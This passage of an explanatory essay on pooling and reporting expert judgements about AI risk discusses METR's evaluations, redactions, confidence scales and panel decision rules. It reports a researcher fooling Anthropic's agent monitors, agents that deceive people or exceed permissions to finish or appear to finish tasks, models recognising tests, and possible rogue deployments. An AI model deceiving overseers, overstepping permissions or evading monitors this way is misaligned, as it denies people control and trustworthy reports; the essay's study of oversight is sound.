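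Such a result would show that Larch's clean test was very weak evidence of safety, but not that Larch is dangerous. Omar's estimate would rise from 1.2% to about 9.5%. If four versions passed and four failed, both assessors would have been badly wrong. They might then settle on a pass rate of about 50%, which would put the risk at 5.5%. This is close to the average of their original estimates, but they would now have evidence for it.

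Petra could object that a model trained to misbehave for an experiment may be worse at recognising tests than one that became dangerous by itself. She should raise this before the experiment, while the researchers can still address it, for example by including versions they have taught to look for signs of a test. The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had trouble finding questions that would bring the two camps together, but they were arguing about the year 2100, which is much harder than resolving a disagreement between two people about one test of one model.

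METR has tried a related approach, using a person in place of the dangerous model. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the monitoring software that checks the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have detected the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

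That conclusion depends on how much a model has to write down to plan something harmful, a question METR raised in October 2025. If the model has to write out every step, the researcher's notes are a good stand-in for its reasoning, and monitors that read the reasoning should catch it. If it can take some steps without writing them down, it is more relevant that the researcher fooled the monitors easily. METR could learn more by repeating the exercise with a researcher who keeps no notes.

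## When assessors cannot see or publish the same evidence

Omar and Petra had both seen the test result they disagreed about. Assessors of frontier AI often haven't seen the same evidence, which makes even their agreement hard to interpret. Suppose Quinn and Rosa each start out thinking there is a 10% chance that Larch is dangerous. Each then reads a confidential file at the developer's office and raises that estimate to 30%. The mean, median and geometric mean of odds all give 30%, but that may be far too low.

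In odds, 10% is 1 to 9 and 30% is 3 to 7. Each assessor's evidence therefore had a likelihood ratio of

(3/7) / (1/9) = 27/7 ≈ 3.86

If both files contained the same test result, there is only one piece of evidence to count, and the combined answer is 30%. If the files contained independent evidence, someone who had read both would multiply the starting odds by 27/7 twice:

1/9 × 27/7 × 27/7 = 81/49

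Odds of 81 to 49 correspond to a probability of about 62%. The files may also overlap. If both assessors saw one result that doubled their odds, and the rest of their evidence was independent, the combined probability is about 45%.

Two results are independent here if, once you know whether Larch is dangerous, learning one doesn't help you predict the other. Results from two tests that use the same faulty scoring program aren't independent, even if different teams ran the tests.

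The coordinator can combine the two judgements without reading either file, but she needs some facts from each assessor:

- the probability the assessor started with;
- how far the evidence moved her, as a likelihood ratio;
- which evidence she used, in enough detail to show whether the other assessor used it too;
- what she asked to see and didn't get.

If Rosa had started at 30% and learnt nothing from her file, only Quinn's evidence would count, and their remaining disagreement would be about the starting probability. When evidence is confidential, the hardest thing to find out is which evidence each assessor used. A developer could help by numbering its documents, so that Quinn and Rosa can compare the numbers of the documents they used without discussing the contents. The coordinator still can't check the likelihood ratios, which are the assessors' own judgements.

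### Four private reports and a public one

A single evaluator that sees everyone's evidence can spot the overlaps itself. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan of this kind, in which METR would regularly assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

The first attempt was the Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May 2026. It covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. According to METR, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each supplied:

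- access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the text a model writes while it reasons;
- non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the text. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation.

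METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence on whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR tested the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategy and anticipating an opponent.

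To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public documents, its own tests and private reports by the companies. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

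METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The reassuring half of this conclusion depended a good deal on private evidence. METR concluded from information about the models' architecture that none of the four companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. That is one reason it expected monitoring of the written reasoning to work. An outsider would have struggled to establish this limitation from the public products alone.

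### Exit, redaction and restraint

METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw for any reason, even after reading its private report, and METR would not have told the public.

Suppose the yearly chance of a rogue deployment is 1% at each of three companies and 10% at a fourth. If these risks are independent, the chance of a rogue deployment at one or more of the four is 12.7% a year. If the fourth company leaves the assessment, the figure for the other three is 3.0%. The public report could be accurate about those three and still mislead readers about the industry. The four companies named in METR's report stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started. Even if nobody left, the option to leave gave every company some bargaining power.

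Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It admitted that several interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Such details can matter together even if none looks important by itself. If ten independent details would each have raised a reader's odds of danger by 10%, together they would have multiplied those odds by 2.6. METR could take the details into account in its own conclusion, so the loss mainly affects readers who want to check it.

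The direction of this bias isn't obvious. A company gains by removing an embarrassing incident, but it may also remove reassuring details about its monitors because an attacker could use them. Anonymising causes a different problem, because readers of four anonymous incidents can't tell whether four companies had one each, which would suggest a common cause, or one badly run company had all four.

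METR also held back to preserve its working relationships. It objected to redactions only when it felt strongly about them, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but it biases the assessment towards the companies if equally weak favourable claims stay in. KSL reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. METR needs that access for its next assessment. It stands by its conclusions despite these pressures. The best check on them would be a second evaluator with the same evidence and no plans to work with the companies again.

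### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned AI.

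Other evaluators get less access, under a system with three levels.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | More information | Doesn't need permission |
| Highest, so far only METR | Close to an employee's | Anthropic can't block it but can ask for certain redactions |

At the highest level, Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. In the spring pilot, a company could remove anything about itself that wasn't already public.

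According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, staff may not share the same categories of information with METR at all, which would be a much stricter limit than a ban on publishing it. In the spring, METR relied on knowledge of the models' architecture to argue that they had to write down long reasoning. If the embedded researchers can't see such details, they will have to take Anthropic's word for that step.

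Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. That would also make their judgements harder to combine, because two evaluators with the same permissions may read different files. A coordinator therefore has to ask what each of them has read.

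OpenAI has also promised to let outside evaluators in. Unlike bank inspectors, who have legal powers, these evaluators depend on an arrangement that each company entered voluntarily.

### The evidence missing in November

METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating came three weeks after that announcement, but the new terms did not cover it. In his statement, quoted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the work had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluators. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

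The data METR saw included scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to its summary, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason. METR did not use the unreleased models and, Brinsa notes, had not asked to.

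METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", because outsiders can't easily assess the evidence or reconcile it with other sources.

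The effect is clearest for bottlenecks, meaning shortages of computing power, data or new ideas that could slow progress. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR also said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers can't see what caused those changes, or judge how likely more information would be to change METR's view again.

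### Why developers keep evidence back

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason deserves serious consideration, because if rapid acceleration is dangerous, a detailed public explanation of how to achieve it could add to the danger METR was trying to measure.

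Anthropic also says that some safety information could help malicious actors. Sharing it privately is risky too, because each additional evaluator that holds it is another target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public AI models and run up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they got nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near-misses.

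These reasons don't show that every redaction was necessary. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, so it had a financial interest in how the findings looked. Outsiders can't tell just by looking at a redaction whether it protects the public, the company's lead over its competitors or its reputation.

OpenAI has been more willing to publish some of its own data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, describes its release of internal measurements of perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that drawback. The comparison with Anthropic is only partly fair, because perplexity shows how good a model has become, while Anthropic was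 withholding the causes of its progress. Developers could often publish results and keep their methods secret, but METR couldn't have determined from results alone how much of the speedup came from AI.

In late September, about six weeks before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra of METR published *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity. Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, not that their judgement on hard scientific questions is sound. If the evidence is public, scientists can tell a thorough evaluator from an overly friendly one. She adds that competitors learn about each other's safety work mostly from what they publish, because sharing details in private is legally and socially difficult.

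That last benefit depends on competitors reading published work, which also worries McCandlish, because they can learn about faster training as well as safety methods. For much of the evidence, though, the two aims don't conflict. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

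### Weighing a dissent without its reasons

Suppose a reviewer called Sven has read the developer's files and dissents from a report's conclusion that the AI model Larch is safe, but the developer has redacted Sven's reasons. A reader can still treat his dissent as evidence if she has some idea of how often he objects.

Say she starts with a 10% chance that Larch is dangerous. If Sven would object to 60% of dangerous models and 15% of safe ones, his dissent has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises her estimate to 31%. If he would instead object to half of safe models, the ratio is 1.2 and her estimate rises to 12%. His record therefore matters a great deal, but redactions also make it hard to build one. Reviewers could get round this by writing down predictions about unreleased models for outsiders to check once the models are public.

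The reader also needs to know whether the majority saw Sven's evidence. If they saw it and weren't persuaded, they disagree with him about how to interpret it, as Omar and Petra did. If only Sven saw it, the majority made their low estimate without it, so that estimate doesn't answer his objection.

Sven can usually say more than "I disagree" without revealing a secret. He can give his own estimate, name the premise he rejects and describe a test that would change his mind. For example, he could write "I put the chance that Larch would try at 20%, not 2%, because of document 41", which keeps the document confidential but tells the developer's board what to read.

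Reasons left out of a published assessment may still be strong. Whether a redaction is a bad sign depends on the rules for what can be removed. If a developer always removes details of architecture, their absence is barely evidence of danger, because the developer would have removed them whether or not they were alarming. Gaps are more suspicious when the developer can choose freely what to remove. Limiting redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance therefore protects honest developers from undue suspicion, as well as protecting readers.

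### Statements, second reviewers and agreed summaries

Readers can use a redaction statement to gauge how much evidence is missing, but not whether that evidence would have worried or reassured them. In the spring pilot, METR stated that it knew of no important redactions apart from those it had marked. In November, it said that most of its best evidence was missing.

An evaluator could fix this by giving two estimates, one based on the public evidence alone and one based on all the evidence. If Quinn said 10% on the public evidence and 30% overall, readers could calculate that the redacted material had a likelihood ratio of 3.86, without learning what the material was. METR did something similar in words when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and said that it would probably have disagreed with the report if it had seen only the evidence presented there.

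Redaction statements also don't cover evidence that a developer never put in its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, though the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reader told only that there were "no redactions" could easily assume that she had the full case.

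A second reviewer with equal access would give readers a check on the first one's judgement. If both read the same files and reach 30%, the estimate stays at 30% because the second reviewer has no new evidence, but it is less likely that the first misread the files or was too generous. If they disagree, readers know that access doesn't explain it. Anthropic's three levels of access can't provide this check, since a SecureBio reviewer and a METR researcher who disagree may have seen different evidence. The drawbacks are cost, a shortage of qualified people and a greater risk of theft. A second reviewer also adds little if the developer picks both for being agreeable.

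METR's staff disagreed about the November evidence even though they had the same access, and METR reported the view that most of them held. It could provide part of the check by also publishing how many staff disagreed with that view and in which direction, which would reveal nothing about Anthropic's methods.

In an agreed summary, the developer and the evaluator settle on a public description of secret evidence. METR's statement about models that can't reason at length without writing the steps down is useful because it is precise enough to support an argument about monitoring but doesn't describe anyone's architecture. The danger is that the two sides agree on wording vague enough to suit both. For example, "less than two" and "roughly two" both fitted METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic, but they leave readers with different impressions. The two sides would do better to agree only on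 the facts, with numbers where possible, and each write their own interpretation.

American criminal courts have a stricter version of this remedy. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the government can ask to replace a secret document with a summary, but the judge allows it only if the summary gives the defendant substantially the same ability to make a defence. If no summary is good enough and the government still refuses to disclose the document, the judge can dismiss charges. In a joint assessment, an evaluator who had read the evidence could likewise decide whether the developer's summary was adequate. A developer that refused to provide an adequate summary would not be allowed to use that evidence to argue that its model is safe.

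This rule would stop a developer from relying on secret evidence in its own favour, but it wouldn't reveal secret evidence against the developer. Someone outside the company would need the power to demand those documents. thezvi takes up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to read METR's full report. Legislators could read the report without publishing it, but they would need their own experts to make sense of evidence that METR and Anthropic both found hard to interpret.

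## Reporting disagreement to those who must decide

Suppose ten assessors tell Larch's developer how likely the model is to cause serious harm within a year. Five say 1%, because they trust its clean test results. The other five say 41%, because they think it recognised that it was being tested. The mean is 21%, a figure none of the ten would defend.

A manager who reads only "21%" might pay for moderate safeguards as a hedge, even though an experiment to find out whether Larch recognised the tests might cost less.

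### Five ways to report a split panel

| Format | What the manager reads | What she doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 21% | That the panel is split |
| Range | 1% to 41% | That nobody is in the middle |
| Distribution | A chart with five assessors at each end | Why they are there |
| Main view with dissents | 1%, though some assessors think the risk is higher | That "some" means half |
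| Scenarios | 1% if Larch didn't recognise the tests, 41% if it did | Which scenario is more likely |

The range is probably the most misleading of these for a split panel, because many readers will assume that the middle is more likely than the ends. A single extreme estimate can also widen it greatly, and an eleventh assessor who said 80% would almost double its width.

A chart of the ten answers shows the split clearly, but a reader can mistake the distribution of opinion for the distribution of the risk. If the developer invited five more people who trust the tests, the column at 1% would double in height without any new evidence.

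Reporting a main view with dissents suits a panel that divides nine to one. If the panel divides five to five, the coordinator has to decide whose view to print first, and rules about what a dissent must contain don't help with that decision.

Scenarios suit this panel best because they depend on whether Larch recognised the tests, which someone can investigate. Their usual weakness is that they come without probabilities, as do the three futures for AI progress in the International AI Safety Report. The coordinator can fix this by asking every assessor how likely it is that Larch recognised the tests. If the average answer is 50%, the combined figure is again 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 41%, or 21%. But the manager now knows that an experiment could move the figure most of the way to 1% or 41%, and she can decide whether to wait for it.

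### Rating the evidence and the agreement separately

None of these formats shows the manager how good the evidence is. IPCC authors report that separately, using a method that Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues set out in a 2010 guidance note. For each finding, they rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this choice, but confidence should rise with both ratings.

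Confidence in this sense is separate from probability, which the authors also state where the evidence allows. They use a second scale, for likelihood, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%.

METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. On the IPCC's scale, that is high agreement and limited evidence. The other evidence METR relied on might raise the evidence rating to medium, and "medium confidence" would then be a fair summary. A reader who knew only that the developer and its outside reviewer agreed would probably have assumed the case was stronger.

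An AI panel would have to adapt the IPCC's method in two ways. IPCC authors mostly assess published research, which anyone can read. If much of the evidence on AI risk is confidential, an evaluator with access may rate it as medium while an outsider can honestly rate it as limited, so the coordinator should state whose rating it is. The panel would also need a finer likelihood scale for catastrophes, because the IPCC's lowest band, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1% and so gives a risk of one in 150 the same label as one in a million.

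### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes a different way to separate what experts think from how much they know. P(doom) is a common shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Lohn works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Lohn starts with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star covers one side in six, and Lohn calls this the Belief in a star. The evidence against it covers two sides, so the Plausibility of a star, which is what remains after subtracting that evidence, is four in six. The difference between Belief and Plausibility, three in six, is ignorance. Someone pressed for a single probability might say one in three, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that answer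 wouldn't show how little of the die she had seen.

An assessor can describe the risk of an AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 100%, which are her certainty that it will happen, her certainty that it won't, and her ignorance. In Lohn's worked example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The combined result depends on how much of the remaining 85% and 80% is certainty that it won't happen and how much is ignorance.

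If the experts mean "I don't know", their combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so Belief in a catastrophe is 0.32. Plausibility is 1 because neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe.

If they mean "I am certain it won't happen", the experts partly contradict each other:

- both point to a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

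Analysts commonly deal with the conflict in two ways. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03/0.71, or about 0.04. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03 but Plausibility rises to 0.32.

Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30% reliable and treats the other 70% as ignorance.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
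|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Either | 32% | 100% |
| "It won't happen" | Dempster | 4% | 4% |
| "It won't happen" | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| "It won't happen", but 30% reliable | Dempster | 8% | 58% |
| "It won't happen", but 30% reliable | Yager | 8% | 59% |

The same two answers can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a version of logarithmic pooling instead. In the 30% case it gives a Belief of about 5%, between the two experts' own figures.

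Lohn applies the idea to the two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, whose first estimates differed by a factor of 250. In principle, both camps could have the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics would then have a lot of evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group would have hardly any, so their disagreement would be about the case for safety. Lohn doubts that this describes the actual camps, given the reasons they offered, but nobody asked them the question that would settle it.

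The formulas should be used more cautiously than the questions. Lohn converts the three numbers into a probability by dividing the certainty for a catastrophe by the sum of the certainties for and against. An expert who assigns 0.001 to a catastrophe, 0.003 to no catastrophe and 0.996 to ignorance therefore has a probability of 25%. Another convention, which splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, gives 50%. Also, few people could say whether their certainty was 0.001 or 0.003.

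Dempster's rule can also produce a conclusion that no member of a divided panel finds likely, as the mean did for the ten assessors. Lohn cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, who made this objection in the 1980s. Suppose one assessor is 99% certain that a deleted file was sabotage, and another is 99% certain that Larch misread its instructions. Each gives the remaining 1% to a software fault. The fault is the only explanation they share, so Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain. Yager's rule gives it 0.01% and treats the rest as ignorance, which describes the panel much better.

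Lohn admits that experts may be no better at judging these quantities than at judging probabilities, which they have more practice stating. He advises officials to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence for it is and how strong the evidence against it is. A coordinator could add those two questions to any elicitation and ignore the formulas.

### Whether to report a probability of catastrophe at all

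Estimates of the probability that AI will kill everyone now reach a wide audience. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the probability above 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on such estimates.

A probability can be justified by past frequencies, by theory or by personal judgement. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no comparable record for extinction by AI. Astronomers can combine data on thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a large one will occur, but nobody has a theory of technology and government that would support such a calculation. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's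 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

Forecasters can sometimes earn trust through their record, without explaining their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor think this fails for rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second reports 1% for anything less likely than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

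Those huge numbers depend on the questions' probabilities being evenly spread, which means only one question in a hundred concerns a risk below 1%. If a coordinator asked only about events with a true probability of 0.1%, about 450 independent questions would on average favour the accurate forecaster by 20 to 1. But no similar set of questions exists for extinction, which is the more important part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

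They also object on political grounds that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that a number without a method behind it doesn't provide one. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, who previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. The reply's best point is that they make estimates too, but in words. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and the product manager asks by how much. Officials can't avoid such judgements either. A minister who refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that would prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe is acting as if its probability were below one in 1,000. A policy that is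 worthwhile when the risk is negligible may be far too weak if the risk is 10%.

The reply adds that changes in an estimate are informative. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some news outlets still predicted that it would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters did well on this one question, but they had troop movements to watch and past invasions to compare it with.

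Another example in the reply supports the use of numbers more strongly than its writer intended. A sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. She thinks there is a 1% chance that a cyberattack using AI will shut down the American power grid for a day, and she would raise her estimate to one in 1,000 if that happened. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-1,000 risk is already one in 100,000, ten times her starting estimate. Nobody could have caught the mistake if she had described the risks as "negligible" and "somewhat more worrying" instead.

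Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies less strongly to most joint assessments. Both accept that forecasts may help companies make decisions, and they welcome forecasts of measurable milestones. Assessors who judge one model's risks over the next few months can reason from tests and incidents. For human extinction by 2100, a pooled figure mostly reflects which experts the coordinator asked, so she should publish it only with their reasons and the spread of their estimates. Some researchers who collect these estimates seem to be moving toward this view. According to Lohn, the team behind the adversarial collaboration has since called for giving more weight to other frameworks, including his own.

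### Three rules for deciding

The developer also needs a rule for turning the assessors' views into a decision. Three obvious ones are to hold Larch back if any credible assessor can't rule out the danger, if the panel's central estimate is above an action level, or if a majority thinks Larch is dangerous.

To compare them, we assume that each assessor has a 60% chance of finding signs of danger if Larch is dangerous, and a 10% chance of wrongly finding them if it is safe. An assessor who finds signs puts the risk at 30% and objects to the release, while one who doesn't puts it at 1%. The central estimate is the mean, with an action level of 10%. In panels of the sizes below, the mean passes 10% when at least a third of the assessors find signs.

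The calculation also assumes that the assessors make their mistakes independently. Each cell gives the chance of a false alarm if Larch is safe, then the chance of missing the danger if it isn't.

| Assessors | Any objection | Mean above 10% | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 40% | 10%, 40% | 10%, 40% |
| 3 | 27%, 6% | 27%, 6% | 3%, 35% |
| 9 | 61%, 0.03% | 5%, 3% | 0.1%, 27% |
| 21 | 89%, almost 0 | 0.3%, 0.4% | almost 0, 17% |

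If any single objection is enough to stop a model, a large panel will almost never miss a danger but will stop most safe models. A developer that wants to avoid having safe models stopped has a reason to keep the panel small or to dispute who counts as credible.

The majority rule produces few false alarms, but a larger panel misses fewer dangers only if each assessor is more likely than not to notice them. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result. If independent people are each more likely to be right than wrong, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, and the reverse holds if each is more likely to be wrong. Suppose Larch hides its intentions well and each assessor has only a 40% chance of noticing. Under the majority rule, the panel then misses the danger 65% of the time with three assessors, 73% with nine, and 83% with 21.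 Using the median as the central estimate doesn't help, because in an odd-sized panel the median is above the action level only when a majority of the answers are.

The mean does well in the table partly because of the figures chosen. If assessors who found signs said 90% instead of 30%, a single such assessor out of nine could raise the mean above 10%, and false alarms would rise from 5% to 61%.

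The best rule depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. With a panel of nine and a 10% chance that Larch is dangerous, the mean rule has the lowest expected loss of the three if a missed danger is between about two and 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the majority rule is best, and above it the developer should act on any objection. For a catastrophe the ratio could easily be in the thousands, which is a good argument for letting one credible assessor stop a release.

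In practice, assessors' judgements are rarely independent, because they often rely on the same tests. If one dangerous model in five recognises every test and shows no assessor any sign of danger, all three rules miss at least 20% of dangerous models, however many assessors the developer hires. Using different kinds of evidence would help more than enlarging the panel.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) show in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a split vote needn't mean the assessment failed, though officials may also take it that way. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers are on each side about 61% of the time. The result applies to people as well as AI models.

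The margin of a vote matters more than the size of the panel. If each adviser is right 70% of the time and the odds start even, each extra vote on one side multiplies that side's odds by 7/3. A two-vote margin gives the majority about an 84% chance of being right, whether the vote was 8 to 6 or 2 to 0. The coordinator should therefore report the count. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a unanimous vote looks the same whether the panel is right or wrong, so it deserves some suspicion if the assessors could all have made the same mistake.

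### What developers do when they cannot rule out a danger

Developers already use a version of the first rule, though they are usually the only assessors of their own models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In May of that year, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, although it had not established that the model needed them.

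OpenAI used the same wording about cyberattacks on 7 August 2026, when it said that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026), and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

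In Lohn's terms, OpenAI's August statement was about Plausibility and its September one about Belief. The weaker August claim was enough to justify stricter controls inside the company. In response to the stronger September claim, OpenAI limited who could use which abilities but still went ahead with the release. Requiring little evidence for a precaution is reasonable when the precaution is easy to reverse, because a false alarm that leads to a filter does much less harm than one that cancels a product.

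The "cannot rule out" standard is hard to apply without a number, because no test can rule out a danger completely. If Larch behaves well in 300 independent test runs, the developer can rule out a misbehaviour rate above 1% with about 95% confidence, provided the tests resemble real use. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean runs. A developer that promises to act whenever it "cannot rule out" a danger should state the rate and confidence level it means. Otherwise a developer that wants to release a model can decide that a few dozen clean runs are enough, and an opponent of the release can always ask for more.

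### Do companies act on outside findings?

Even a clear report may have no effect on the developer. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They classified 211 of the 1,120 separate findings in these reports as unfavourable findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

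Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers found that governments had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in policy to some degree, but only one case involved binding action.

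These figures measure only what companies disclose, and companies may do more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that evaluators share their full findings privately with the developer before publication, as METR did in its pilots. A developer could then fix a problem without ever mentioning who found it. Anthropic addressed several of METR's objections to its first sabotage report before METR published its review, but rewriting an argument is not a safeguard and would not have met the Belfer Center's definition. The share of findings that led to some change could therefore be well above 14%. It could also be below 14%, since a company may credit an evaluator for a fix it had already planned.

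Outsiders have no good way to narrow this down. Brundage and colleagues make the same complaint about developers' safety claims in general. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses a form of disclosure that would make it even harder. Evaluators would announce a review's purpose and dates but publish none of its findings, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed anything.

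The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up. In the simplest version, the developer would publish a reply to every significant finding, stating whether it had fixed the problem, planned to fix it by a certain date, or rejected the finding, and why. If the details were dangerous, it could describe the finding in general terms and give the full reply to the evaluator, who would later report whether the fix had worked.
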